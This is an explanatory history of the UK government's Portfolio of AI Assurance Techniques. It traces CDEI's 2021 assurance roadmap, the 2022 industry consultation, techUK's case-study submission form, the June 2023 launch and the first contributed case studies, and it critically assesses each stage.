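# The UK Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques: Origins and 2023 Launch

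## AI assurance and the 2021 roadmap

The Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques is a catalogue of case studies on GOV.UK, the British government's website, in which organisations describe how they check that an AI system is trustworthy. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, built the first edition with the trade association techUK. CDEI announced it on 7 June 2023, in *From principles to practice* (2023), as a resource for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or buys AI systems.

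### CDEI and techUK

The government set up CDEI in 2018 to advise it on AI and other data-driven technologies. Roger Taylor, the first chair, wrote in CDEI's *Two year review* (2021) of a firm belief that ethics and innovation do not conflict, and much of CDEI's later work on assurance rests on that belief. Its independence was always a little uncertain. In early 2020 The Global Legal Post, in *UK government advisory body rules out setting up an AI regulator*, described it as an independent public body, and ministers then intended to put it on a statutory footing. In practice CDEI sat inside the department for digital, culture, media and sport (DCMS). In February 2023 it moved to the new department for science, innovation and technology (DSIT). The government later renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and the page for DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* (2025) describes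 the unit as one of the department's directorates. CDEI could advise, publish and bring people together, but it had no power to inspect companies or make them disclose anything.

techUK represents the UK technology industry. A trade association speaks for the companies that pay its subscriptions, and technology companies stand to gain when customers trust AI and to lose when checks are slow, costly or compulsory. Its deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, put the position openly in December 2021, in a statement for CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes world first roadmap*. Walker welcomed CDEI's plans and asked that assurance checks be "genuinely pro-innovation, proportionate" and in line with existing rules. The same press release carried statements from two ministers, a Twitter executive on CDEI's advisory board, the Confederation of British Industry and the British Standards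 Institution. Nobody spoke for the people about whom AI systems make decisions.

### What assurance means

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria, such as a regulation, a technical standard or a set of ethical guidelines. CDEI gave its fullest account of the idea in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (the Roadmap), published on 8 December 2021. It issued a brief version for decision makers and an extended version with more of the research. CDEI argued that well-founded trust in an AI system requires solving two problems. The information problem is getting reliable evidence of whether the system deserves trust. The communication problem is conveying that evidence, in a form they can use, to the people who must decide whether to rely on the system. If either problem goes unsolved, people may trust a system that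 harms them or refuse one that would have helped.

Financial audit deals with both problems for company accounts, and CDEI borrowed its structure. A company's directors draw up the accounts, an outside accountant examines them, and investors and lenders, who cannot go through the books themselves, read the accountant's conclusion. CDEI listed five elements of such an arrangement: three separate parties, a measurable subject matter, criteria to measure it against, enough evidence of good enough quality, and a stated conclusion. For an AI recruitment tool, the developer takes the directors' role, an independent assessor takes the accountant's, and an employer considering buying the tool reads the assessor's conclusion.

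Accountants work from agreed criteria, but AI assessors in 2021 mostly had none. CDEI conceded in the extended version that existing AI "auditing" was closer to advice, because so much depended on the auditor's judgement. This is a problem for any catalogue of techniques, since two organisations can both report a bias audit but have measured quite different things.

### Where the Roadmap came from

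CDEI's press release presented the Roadmap as an answer to calls from industry and public bodies for an ecosystem of assurance tools and services. The one public body it named was the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises on ethical standards in public office, but this overstates what the Committee had asked for. The Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020) endorsed a role for CDEI in advising government and regulators. DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021) describes the relevant recommendation, which was for a "regulatory assurance body" to find gaps in regulation. Assurance in that sense means checking that regulators have AI covered, which is very different from a market of firms that audit algorithms for a fee.

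Some of the Committee's other recommendations came closer. It asked for compulsory, published impact assessments of AI in the public sector, and for tools on government buying platforms to help public bodies find AI products that met their ethical requirements. CDEI's November 2020 review of bias in algorithmic decision-making is still a more convincing precursor, because CDEI had already pointed there to the need for industry standards and professional services to help organisations deal with biased algorithms.

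CDEI had started work on assurance in 2020, and it published its early thinking in three blog posts on consecutive days in April 2021. *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) described a fragmented market in which people used the word "audit" for two different activities, and reported that researchers at University College London (UCL) had run four pilots on AI systems in industry. *User needs for AI assurance* (2021) sorted the users of assurance into six groups: policymakers, regulators, executives who buy or deploy AI, developers, frontline staff, and the individuals whom AI systems affect. These groups have conflicting interests. For example, a developer may say that the product is only a tool and the buyer must use it correctly, and the buyer may reply that the developer should have made it work. CDEI thought both might be responsible and noted that regulators had not yet issued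 guidance to settle the question.

The last post, *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), split the techniques into two families. Compliance assurance, such as certification, compares a system with an existing standard and requires an independent third party. Risk assurance is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do, and it does not require an independent assessor. It includes impact assessments and bias audits. In a bias audit, a tester might submit two equally good CVs, one under a white British name and one under a South Asian name, and compare the outcomes. CDEI named the lack of accepted standards as the main barrier to compliance assurance, so most of the assurance that organisations could show the public in the next few years was likely to be risk assurance, often of their own systems.

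CDEI promised the Roadmap in *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021), its work programme for the year, as a plan for making the UK a global leader in an "emerging AI assurance industry". The government made the Roadmap official policy in September, when the *National AI Strategy* (2021) listed its publication among the actions for the next three months, and CDEI published it within that time.

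### Six priorities and a five-year vision

CDEI identified six areas in which the ecosystem had to develop.

| Priority | CDEI's view of the situation in 2021 | What CDEI wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Limited, and mostly about risks to reputation | Organisations that understand AI risks and know which ones they answer for |
| Market | Young, fragmented and geared to developers | A competitive range of services that fit their purpose |
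| Standards | Many efforts, often of the wrong kind for assurance | Common ways to measure risk, and standards for managing AI |
| Professionalisation | No clear model | Routes to accreditation, worked out with existing professional bodies |
| Regulation | Promising work by a few regulators | Regulators who turn their concerns into requirements that an assessor can check |
| Independent research | Weak links with industry | Companies that make room for outside researchers |

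CDEI's vision was for the UK to have a thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem within five years of the roadmap's publication, by 8 December 2026. Established professional services firms and start-ups would independently verify whether AI systems do what their makers claim. CDEI didn't specify how to measure "thriving", so there is no clear test of whether the target has been met, but in 2026 techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* still described practitioners as lacking clear roles, career paths and standard training.

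CDEI acknowledged that assurance can go wrong. Companies might commission checks only on whatever threatened their reputation, which it called "ethics washing". It doubted that a developer's own checks would, in many cases, earn trust without independent verification. But companies worried about their trade secrets may refuse to give outside assessors access to models and data. Even mature assurance systems fail. CDEI cited Volkswagen, which programmed cars to show false emissions figures in tests, and the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. Most of these warnings also apply to a catalogue that organisations fill with accounts of their own work.

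### The £4 billion comparison

The Roadmap also had an industrial purpose. CDEI used the UK's cyber security industry as its model of a mature assurance market, reporting that the industry had 43,000 full-time staff and added almost £4 billion to the economy in 2019. It wrote that AI assurance could be worth "multiple billions" if it followed the same course, but gave no estimate of how many organisations would buy assurance, what they would pay, or when the market would reach that size.

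The press release of the same day changed the wording, calling the cyber security industry a "£4 billion cyber assurance industry", although cyber security companies also sell firewalls, monitoring and other things that are not assurance. In the 2023 launch post CDEI went further and, citing cyber security's success, put the potential value of AI assurance itself at almost £4 billion. The figure was for cyber security's contribution in 2019, so applying it to AI assurance, with no date given, is an analogy rather than a forecast. Two later UK government publications, *Introduction to AI assurance* and *Assuring a responsible future for AI*, again give nearly £4 billion as the value of cyber security.

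In the extended version, CDEI cited research for the Open Data Institute that had counted 890 data assurance firms in the UK, with 30,000 staff. Checking AI is much more like checking data than like running a company's network defences, but CDEI left the comparison with data assurance out of the launch post.

Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, disputed the analogies with cyber security and accounting altogether. They argued that both are mature industries with settled regulation, certification and standards, and that neither is as broad as AI assurance. AI also changes quickly while standards take years to write, so a standard may be out of date by the time anyone can certify against it. They also said that until accreditation exists, a company that vouches for an AI system in effect takes on the risk if the system fails, and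 they wanted some way for assurer and developer to share that risk.

All six authors worked for Holistic AI, a London company that sells AI assurance and that CDEI had named in the extended Roadmap as its example of a risk assessment provider. Their plea for shared risk is therefore what one would expect from an assurance company. Their objection to the cyber security analogy is harder to explain by self-interest, because the comparison with a £4 billion industry is flattering to a company like theirs. The objection is also sound, and it weakens the economic case more than the case for assurance itself, which they accepted.

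### A work programme without a catalogue

CDEI ended the Roadmap with its own plans for 2021/22, under three headings. To enable good practice, it would publish an AI assurance guide for practitioners and build assurance into its projects with defence organisations, police forces and local authorities. To influence standards and regulation, it would support a new AI Standards Hub and advise on data protection reform and the coming White Paper on AI regulation. To bring people together, it would hold a series of events to work out a shared strategy and convene a forum on accreditation with bodies such as the UK Accreditation Service and the chartered accountants' institute.

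Neither version of this programme includes a catalogue of case studies. The closest thing to one is a table in the extended version that lists nine assurance techniques, from impact assessment to formal verification (mathematical proof that a system satisfies a requirement), with a named example of each. For impact assessment, CDEI chose the Canadian government's compulsory questionnaire, which has 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. Four of the other examples are commercial products, from Holistic AI, Etiq AI, Fiddler and Imandra. The entries are not case studies, because they describe what a tool or scheme offers without following a client through using it or reporting a result. CDEI also called the guide a "living document" that it would update as practice developed, and invited partners to help with further "practical resources".

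The Portfolio's format was already familiar in government. In May 2021, DCMS told the Committee on Standards in Public Life that it wanted to expand a data ethics web page for civil servants into a repository of papers, principles and "practical case studies". CDEI did not cite that page when it launched the Portfolio, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

The Portfolio originated in the Roadmap only in a limited sense. By December 2021, CDEI had listed techniques, paired each with a real example, issued an open invitation to partners, and concluded that many organisations did not know which risks to check for or how. It had not decided to collect case studies. At the launch, CDEI traced the Portfolio to its later *Industry temperature check* (2022), for which it had asked companies what was stopping them from using AI assurance.

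## What companies told the government in 2022

CDEI gathered the evidence for the *Industry temperature check* (the Temperature Check) over much of 2022 and published the report on 7 December. The case for a catalogue depends a good deal on who CDEI asked and how it interpreted their replies.

### Two roundtables, a symposium, interviews and a survey

The consultation had four parts. In March and April 2022 the minister for technology and the digital economy hosted two roundtables on how government could help an assurance market grow. AI developers attended the first and companies that sell assurance attended the second.

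In July CDEI and techUK held a symposium, online and at techUK's London office. techUK divided the afternoon into three sessions covering the techniques its members already used, technical standards, and differences between sectors. It told members beforehand that their views would inform policy and "the development of practical tools and guidance".

CDEI also ran semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer covers set topics but can ask follow-up questions. The interviewees worked for organisations of all sizes in finance, IT, healthcare, consulting and recruitment. CDEI did not report how many people it interviewed or how many attended the other events.

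The online survey came last, and CDEI announced it on 10 October in a privacy notice, *Research into AI assurance methods* (2022), less than two months before the findings appeared. It was for organisations in recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicles, and 41 people responded. CDEI staff explained in a blog post, *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), that they had picked these sectors because their main risks differ: discrimination in recruitment, fraud and cyberattack in finance, and death or injury on the roads. They expected this range of risks to reveal most of the barriers that other industries face too.

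CDEI then used thematic analysis to sort all of this material into recurring themes. This method is good at finding the range of opinions in a group but poor at showing how common each one is. CDEI reported what "many participants" thought but never gave the number of participants who held a view.

### What participants thought of assurance

CDEI heard mostly favourable views of assurance. Participants believed strongly that it gave a company "a competitive edge", because it won customers' trust and prevented bad publicity. They mentioned impact assessments more than any other technique, often as a first step that showed which further checks a system needed. They wanted light checks for low-risk uses and several techniques together for high-risk ones. Many preferred outside assessors to their own staff, but they worried about the assessors' quality and wanted some form of accreditation to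 identify good ones.

Companies described several obstacles to AI assurance. Staff at companies that build AI often didn't know its particular risks, or knew them but couldn't address them. Staff at companies that buy AI often didn't realise they might have to monitor it after the purchase. Senior managers who had never heard of responsible AI did not pay for it. Formal standards took time and money to adopt, which was hardest for small companies. Assurance providers measured different things in different ways, so customers could not easily compare them. Companies also hesitated to spend money on techniques that future regulation might make irrelevant.

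### The rankings

The survey asked respondents to choose the three most pressing barriers in their sector. CDEI turned the results into ratings of high, medium or low priority, and marked the rest "not identified". These are the main ones:

| Barrier | Recruitment | Finance | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
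| Lack of signposted best practice | Not identified | High | High |
| Lack of awareness of techniques | Medium | High | Low |
| Lack of awareness of standards | Not identified | High | Medium (high in the vehicles chapter) |
| Regulatory uncertainty | Not identified | High | Low |
| No way to get recognition for assurance | Not identified | Low | High |
| Cost of standards | Not identified | Not identified (low in the finance chapter) | Low |

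Only the first row is rated high priority in all three sectors, and the interviews and events support this finding best. The other rows need more caution. CDEI did not publish the number of votes for each barrier or the number of respondents in each sector, and did not explain the threshold for "high". If all 41 respondents chose three barriers, they cast 123 votes. The sector chapters list 13 barriers each, so each barrier received an average of about three votes per sector, and one or two people could have changed a rating.

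CDEI warned that a barrier might exist even if nobody had chosen it. For recruitment, eight of the 13 barriers had no responses, which CDEI said might reflect a smaller group of respondents. One of the eight was regulatory uncertainty, but CDEI still discussed it as a key barrier for recruitment, presumably because of what it had heard elsewhere.

In the vehicles chapter, CDEI also disagreed with its respondents, who had given high priority to the barrier "relevant standards not available". CDEI left this barrier out of its cross-sector table. It took the answer as a sign that respondents did not know what existed, since one database listed over 175 standards for connected and automated driving. That may be right, but an engineer who knew the database well and found nothing in it for a particular machine learning component would have given the same answer, and a better index would not help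 them.

### From findings to a catalogue

Participants asked for "concrete and operational guidance", especially on which techniques and standards applied to them. They cited the AI Standards Hub, a government-backed website with a searchable database of standards, as a good example. CDEI reported similar interest in repositories or libraries that would show how techniques were relevant to a given sector, and small companies suggested a library of free tools. These responses fairly directly support some kind of catalogue, but they leave open what it should contain.

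CDEI gave two purposes for its planned portfolio of case studies. In the finance chapter, it offered the portfolio in response to companies that did not know which techniques existed and to a reported demand for a "centralised repository". In the vehicles chapter, where awareness of techniques was a low priority, it offered the portfolio to people who wanted to know what good practice looked like. The table at the end of the report gives the second purpose. It lists the portfolio as the response to the lack of signposted good practice, and a forthcoming database from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, as the response to the lack of awareness of techniques.

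Someone who does not know which techniques exist needs a nearly complete index that is easy to search, while someone who has heard of bias audits and must now run one needs a few detailed accounts, including what went wrong. Case studies suit the second person much better, because a collection of them covers only what organisations choose to submit. After the launch, CDEI no longer distinguished between these needs. Scott wrote on CDEI's behalf in *Introducing CDEI’s Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques to the AI Standards Hub* that research participants often did not know which techniques existed or how to apply them, and presented the Portfolio as the solution to both problems.

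CDEI had also settled on practical guidance before it had all the evidence, saying in the October privacy notice that developing such guidance would be the next stage of its work. Bidding closed on 2 November for a £75,000 DCMS contract to build an "interactive online tool" for the assurance programme, according to an award notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement website. DCMS did not describe the tool further in the notice, so it may have been unrelated to the case studies. The case studies were already coming in, though. In its submission form, *AI Assurance case studies*, techUK called the repository a "next step" after the engagement exercises, and on the day the Temperature Check appeared, CDEI announced that submissions were "still open".

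None of this is improper. By the autumn, CDEI had held the roundtables and the symposium and may well have heard enough there to justify a catalogue. But the survey, the only part of the consultation with a published number of participants, probably did more to confirm the plan than to produce it.

### What case studies could and could not change

A catalogue could help most with the lack of signposted best practice, provided that somebody checks that the practice in it is good. It could also make people more aware of techniques, if they find it. It could do less about the lack of knowledge and skills, the one barrier that all three sectors rated high. A manager can learn from a case study what a competent assessment involves, but the company still needs someone able to carry one out. CDEI's remedies for that barrier were an online course and guidance for recruiters.

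Vehicle companies wanted recognition for the assurance they already did, and asked for certification or a kitemark that would serve as proof to customers. A place in a government catalogue gives them some recognition, but it proves very little because the entry is a published description of the company's own work.

A catalogue can do little about cost or regulatory uncertainty. A free example may save a small company some searching, but adopting a standard takes as much labour as before. CDEI could match a technique to the government's proposed principles for AI regulation, but only a regulator can tell a company that using it will be enough to comply. CDEI left regulatory uncertainty to the coming White Paper and to work with regulators. Recruitment was the hardest case because it had no dedicated regulator and several regulators had a partial interest in it.

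Low demand for assurance could mean that companies don't understand it or that they have no strong reason to buy it. If they don't understand it, good examples of the benefits might persuade them. CDEI leaned towards this explanation and proposed to demonstrate the return on investment to senior managers. But its findings on recruitment suggest the second explanation. Recruiters often bought AI tools from suppliers and assumed that the suppliers had done the checks, and a company that believes this has no reason to consult a catalogue of assurance techniques.

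The ratings also fit the idea that regulation creates demand. Finance, which has the Financial Conduct Authority, rated lack of demand as medium. Recruitment, which had no dedicated regulator, and automated vehicles, where the rules were at an early stage, both rated it high. With so few respondents this is only a hint, but participants also named compliance as a key driver of assurance. Later work agrees with them. *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI in March 2026, attributes demand for independent assurance to regulation, liability or market expectations, and adds that it will also grow as people come to appreciate the risks of AI. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, based on research for the government, lists "positive externalities" among four barriers in the market, meaning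 that some of the benefit of a purchase goes to people other than the buyer. Companies therefore buy less assurance than would be best for everyone, and better information about techniques does not change that.

### "Anecdotal" evidence and a larger study

The people CDEI heard from were not typical of British business. Companies that join a discussion of AI assurance are likely to care about it already, and those at the second roundtable sold it. Their enthusiasm for the "competitive edge" is therefore unsurprising. Companies that had never thought about assurance were the least likely to take part, though they were the most important audience for a catalogue. The list of participants also does not include members of the public affected by AI systems, although in 2021 CDEI had counted them among the users of assurance.

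The government came to a similar judgement. On 7 December 2023, a year after the Temperature Check and six months after the Portfolio's launch, it published an award notice for new research (Contracts Finder, 2023). In the notice, the officials behind the assurance programme described their 2022 survey as "small-scale" and wrote that much of the evidence was "anecdotal from a small number of stakeholders". They had a reason to criticise earlier work, since they were justifying new spending, but the description is fair. The £135,811.49 contract went to the consultancy DG Cities and ran from late November 2023 to March 2024.

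The government published the results in November 2024 as *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024). Houghton and King surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries and interviewed 30 leaders from the same three sectors that CDEI had chosen. The study was much larger, but it mainly examined which words businesses use for assurance and whether a tool to translate between them would help. Houghton and King did not ask respondents to rank the 2022 barriers again, so their results cannot confirm or refute the table.

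The two mostly agree where they overlap. Only 44% of respondents felt comfortable showing that their AI complied with UK regulations. (*Understanding how we describe trustworthy, responsible and ethical AI*, Houghton's blog post about the study, at one point gives 44% as the share who were *not* confident, which appears to be a slip.) Respondents attributed this lack of confidence to not understanding the UK's regulatory approach (52%), assurance techniques (50%) and AI assurance in general (48%). The knowledge gap that CDEI found among a few dozen companies therefore also appears in a large sample. Regulation looks more important than in 2022, when only finance rated uncertainty about it as high, though a question about compliance naturally draws answers about regulation.

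Houghton and King's figures on awareness of techniques complicate the earlier finding. Almost everyone knew of risk assessment (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audit (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%), and only about a third knew of model cards (37%) or red teaming (35%). Model cards are short documents on what a model is for and how well it performs, and in red teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Businesses used the familiar techniques long before AI, and people who know of risk assessment may not be able to do one on a machine learning system. Worked examples, which the Portfolio provides, would help more than a list with those techniques, though a list would still be useful for the newer ones.

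The UK government drew on this study in 2024 when it listed the Portfolio among the steps it had already taken to improve understanding and concluded that "further action is required". It still blamed weak demand largely on customers' poor understanding of AI's risks, the rules and the value of assurance.

The terms companies used could also affect whether they found the catalogue. When asked which term they preferred for the process of making sure that AI works as intended, 30% of respondents chose "AI governance" and 10% chose "AI assurance". CDEI had offered the Portfolio to financial services companies that did not know what techniques existed, but only 10% in that sector used the term "AI assurance". One interviewee at a bank called it "too woolly" and preferred to talk about risk management.

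## The call for case studies and the June 2023 launch

techUK began collecting case studies before CDEI had published its research. It used an online form with 17 questions. The form has no date, but techUK refers in it to the July symposium as a past event, and on 7 December 2022 CDEI was still inviting companies to submit. It must therefore have gone online in the second half of 2022.

### What techUK asked

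Six questions were compulsory. An organisation had to give its name, sector, the category of technique, the functions of the AI system, a description of the technique of up to 200 words, and the proposed regulatory principles to which the technique was most relevant. The other questions were optional. techUK asked why the organisation had chosen the technique, at what stage of the system's life the technique was used, who carried it out, and who would hear about the result or act on it. It also asked which other techniques and business processes were used alongside the technique, and what its main benefits and limitations were.

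techUK gave examples of the limitations it had in mind, such as poor access to reliable information about the system or a lack of clear thresholds for judging it. Those are good prompts, and honest answers to them would probably be the most useful part of a case study for anyone about to try the same thing. But a company could leave the question blank and still submit a valid form.

The answers also had to be short, with a combined limit of 900 words, including 200 for the description. An engineer who wants to repeat a bias audit needs to know which groups the auditors compared, what data they used, how they measured fairness, and how large a difference they treated as a problem. That would be hard to fit into 200 words along with an explanation of what the product is.

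### What techUK did not ask

In the form, techUK did not ask what the check had found, whether anyone changed the AI system afterwards, or what the work cost. It also did not ask which technical standards the assessor used, although CDEI's respondents had named the cost of standards and poor awareness of them as barriers. Nor did it ask for independent confirmation, such as a statement from a customer or a copy of an assessor's report. Respondents could mention an outside assessor when answering an optional question about who carried out the technique, but techUK did not ask the assessor to vouch for the account.

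The form only partly covered the five elements of assurance that CDEI had listed in the Roadmap. Respondents could name the parties and describe the system, but the form had no question about the evidence or the conclusion, and the only criteria techUK asked about were the government's broad principles.

There were reasons not to ask for much detail on the form. Companies worry about trade secrets, their clients may not want to be named, and a longer form would have drawn fewer replies to a catalogue that did not yet exist. Still, an optional question about whether anyone outside the organisation had checked the results would have added very little work, and readers could have learned something even if a company left it blank.

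### How CDEI chose

techUK passed on the answers to every question except the first, which asked for an email address. It did not share contact details with CDEI, but said it might ask respondents for permission to put them in touch with CDEI to expand on a case study. This is ordinary data protection practice. It also meant that CDEI knew which organisation had written a submission but was expected to go through the industry's trade association if it wanted to ask about it.

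CDEI's staff were to "sift and quality assure" the submissions according to their relevance to AI assurance, to AI trustworthiness and to the proposed principles. All three criteria concern relevance rather than quality, so a clear account of a badly designed audit would meet them.

The law firm Burges Salmon counted fourteen case studies at the launch, but CDEI did not say in its launch post how many submissions it had received or turned down, so it is hard to tell how selective it was.

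### The £75,000 online tool

The £75,000 contract for an "interactive online tool" went to Create Change London Ltd, a small company. According to the award notice from DCMS (2023), the work ran from 9 January to 8 May 2023. The department chose the company from a framework, a list of suppliers already qualified for government work. CDEI moved from DCMS to DSIT while the contract was running.

The tool was probably connected with the Portfolio. It belonged to the AI Assurance Programme, whose next announced product was an online catalogue of case studies, and the contract ended 30 days before the launch. But the notice does not mention case studies, so the connection is not confirmed.

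The UK government's technical record for the catalogue shows that it runs on "finder", GOV.UK's own system for searchable lists, rather than purpose-built software. This is also some evidence against simply matching the £75,000 to the Portfolio. If the money did go towards the Portfolio, it may have paid for research, design or a prototype, or for a separate site that the government decided not to use.

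By 2026 the catalogue had six search filters: type of AI, sector, regulatory principle, business function, assurance technique, and whether the approach is technical, procedural or educational. Four of them closely match compulsory tick-box questions in techUK's form, which suggests that techUK and CDEI had a searchable catalogue in mind before any contractor started work. techUK had also asked about the stage of the system's life and who carried out the technique, but neither became a filter. A reader who wants only assessments by outsiders therefore has to open the case studies one at a time.

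### The White Paper

CDEI had already promised in the Temperature Check, quoted by Burges Salmon, to publish "a portfolio of AI assurance case studies" in spring 2023. The government repeated the promise on 29 March in its White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (DSIT, 2023), but called the product a "Portfolio of AI assurance techniques". The new title sounds more like an index of methods, though the contents were still case studies.

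The purpose had also changed. In December, CDEI had offered the case studies to companies that wanted to see good practice. In the White Paper, DSIT said the Portfolio would help innovators understand how assurance supports "wider AI governance" and would show how the techniques align with its principles for regulation.

This fitted the government's plan to regulate AI without a new law or regulator, at least at first. Existing regulators would interpret a common set of principles for their own sectors, and DSIT expected later to give them a legal duty to have due regard to the principles, unless the system worked well without one. Companies would have to show that their systems were safe or fair, and industry and civil society had asked for practical tools to help them comply. The tools DSIT listed were assurance techniques and technical standards. It could provide a catalogue of examples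 quickly and cheaply.

When techUK wrote its form, the government was still proposing six principles, which ministers had announced on 18 July 2022 in *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation*. DSIT reduced them to five in the White Paper, and CDEI used those five when it published the case studies.

| Proposed in July 2022 | White Paper, March 2023 | Meaning in the White Paper |
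|---|---|---|
| Ensure that AI is used safely; ensure that it is technically secure and functions as designed | Safety, security and robustness | Systems work securely and reliably throughout their lives, and someone keeps assessing and managing the risks |
| Make sure that AI is appropriately transparent and explainable | Appropriate transparency and explainability | The relevant people can find out how and why an organisation uses a system, and can understand how it reaches decisions |
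| Embed considerations of fairness | Fairness | Systems do not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes |
| Define legal persons' responsibility for AI governance | Accountability and governance | Organisations oversee AI effectively, and it is clear who answers for what |
| Clarify routes to redress or contestability | Contestability and redress | Where appropriate, people can challenge a harmful decision or outcome |

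Most of this only needed relabelling. DSIT merged the two principles on safety and security because they overlapped so much, so a case study submitted under either could move to the combined one.

Accountability changed more. In the July policy paper, DCMS wrote that liability "must always rest with an identified or identifiable legal person", meaning a particular company or individual. In the White Paper, DSIT asked for good governance and clear lines of accountability, and said it was too soon to decide on liability. Assurance techniques fit the newer version much better. DSIT pointed out that an impact assessment can help an organisation spot risks early and assign people to deal with them. However, it does not settle whether the developer or the buyer is liable when something goes wrong.

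CDEI matched each case study to one or more of the five principles and presented this as a main feature of the Portfolio. In June 2023 the matching was less informative than it may have appeared, because it did not rest on regulators' own interpretations of the principles. DSIT planned to issue the principles to regulators, with initial guidance, within six months of the White Paper's publication, and to encourage regulators to publish their own guidance in the following six months. It had left regulators to decide what fairness meant in each sector. CDEI's "fairness" label therefore identified the subject of a technique but did not mean that the technique would satisfy a regulator.

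### Launch day

The catalogue went online at 08:29 on Wednesday 7 June 2023. This met the spring deadline by the astronomical calendar, but not by the meteorological one, in which spring ends on 31 May.

DSIT published a guidance page, *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, on the same day. It briefly defines eight techniques, from impact assessment to formal verification, and includes a table of the stages at which an organisation can use them. The table is a useful summary for a beginner, but it has bias audits starting only at the development stage, after data gathering and design, even though DSIT defines them as covering unfair bias in the input data. A company that followed the table literally would check its data for bias only after designing a model around that data.

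The launch event began at three o'clock at techUK's London office. techUK had planned opening remarks by Susannah Storey, DSIT's director general for digital technologies and telecoms, followed by an hour-long panel discussion on how businesses could use assurance "to excel in compliance and innovation". techUK's Katherine Holden was to chair it. The panellists were Felicity Burch, CDEI's executive director; Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute; Luis Aranda of the OECD; and Lisa Allen of the Open Data Institute. The panel included no regulator, although the government was relying on regulators to apply the principles.

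Three contributors then had 45 minutes between them to present their case studies: the chip maker Nvidia, the research and technology company Trilateral Research, and Logically, which uses AI to detect misinformation. Nvidia was to send a public policy manager, Trilateral its head of strategic impact and Logically its head of data science, so only Logically's speaker had a job title that suggests working directly with models. techUK's *Event Round-Up* (2023), published five weeks later, mentions the case studies but does not name the companies or describe what they showed.

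According to the round-up, attendees liked being able to filter the case studies by regulatory principle. Speakers worried that countries and sectors would develop incompatible rules. They also called for more ways to measure how well AI systems perform, although techUK had not asked for any measurements in its own form.

The discussion of certification is the most relevant to what the Portfolio could do. According to techUK, participants stressed the need to certify the people who assure AI systems and ensure their competence, as other professions such as accounting do. They also considered the burdens of certification, including whether businesses would accept it. techUK did not attribute these views to particular speakers, so it is unclear how far the government shared them.

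Participants in the 2022 research had asked for much the same thing. A buyer can learn from a case study that a company offers bias audits and how it describes them. Without some form of accreditation, the buyer can't easily tell whether the company does them well, and reading other companies' case studies doesn't help much.

### Aims and the disclaimer

CDEI said it wanted to address the lack of knowledge it had found in 2022, help industry understand AI assurance, and show how organisations can combine techniques. On the guidance page, DSIT particularly addresses people who make decisions about their organisation's use of AI and people involved in buying it for their company.

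These readers don't need the same information as the engineers who build AI. A manager choosing a recruitment tool wants to know what to ask the supplier for, how much a proper check costs and what a bad result looks like. techUK's form produced some information about what to ask for, but nothing about costs or bad results unless a respondent volunteered it. DSIT referred readers who wanted particular tools or metrics to the OECD's catalogue, which was also going to include the Portfolio's case studies.

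In the launch post, CDEI also warned that inclusion "does not represent a government endorsement of the technique or the organisation". It said it aimed to show the range of existing options. DSIT put the same warning on the guidance page.

The disclaimer was necessary because CDEI had selected the submissions for relevance and had no basis for recommending them. A government endorsement would also have given the organisations behind the fourteen entries an advantage over competitors that had not submitted any. But the disclaimer conflicts with the reason CDEI gave for the project in December 2022, when it announced "case studies of AI assurance good practice". Calling something good practice endorses it, at least a little, whereas a range of possible options may include poor ones that the reader has to identify.

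CDEI did not stick to the more cautious description either. Some time after the launch, Nuala Polo replied to a reader's comment under the December post and called the Portfolio "a best practice resource which is regularly updated". The reply was not a policy statement, but many readers would understand a collection of examples on a government website the same way. The disclaimer protects the government if a technique turns out badly, but it gives a company little help in deciding whether to copy that technique.

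### An open invitation

CDEI presented the June version as a first edition and invited organisations in all sectors to contribute to the next. Contributors were to email CDEI directly, so techUK was no longer the intermediary. Scott told readers of the AI Standards Hub that the next edition would come out in September, and asked for ideas on how to position the Portfolio to meet its goals.

CDEI had set no numerical targets for those goals, such as how many companies should use the catalogue or adopt a technique after reading about it. It could easily count new case studies, but a growing catalogue is evidence that organisations want to appear in it, not that buyers and developers find it useful.

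## The first case studies, their critics and their later use

The fourteen case studies in the first edition ranged from stress tests of industrial image models to ethics workshops for start-ups. Computer Weekly's article *CDEI publishes portfolio of AI assurance techniques* named ten of the contributors, and HTN, a health technology news site, named an eleventh.

### Who contributed

Several contributors wrote about AI that they had built themselves. Shell's *Evaluating the performance of machine learning models used in the energy sector* describes how the company tested about 15 deep-learning models that divide images into meaningful regions. The models run in sequence, so a mistake in one can affect the next. Shell's developers tested each model separately and then the whole sequence, and ran stress tests to find how poor the data could get before the results became unreliable.

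Logically AI's *Testing and monitoring AI models used to counter online misinformation* describes how the company monitors its models after release. It looks for problems such as concept drift, in which the thing a model predicts changes over time and the predictions get worse. Mind Foundry's *Using Continuous Metalearning to govern AI models used for fraud detection* describes similar supervision of models that pick out suspicious insurance claims. Trilateral Research's *Ethical impact assessment, risk assessment, transparency reporting, bias mitigation and co-design* covers CESIUM, a system that helps public agencies identify children at risk of exploitation.

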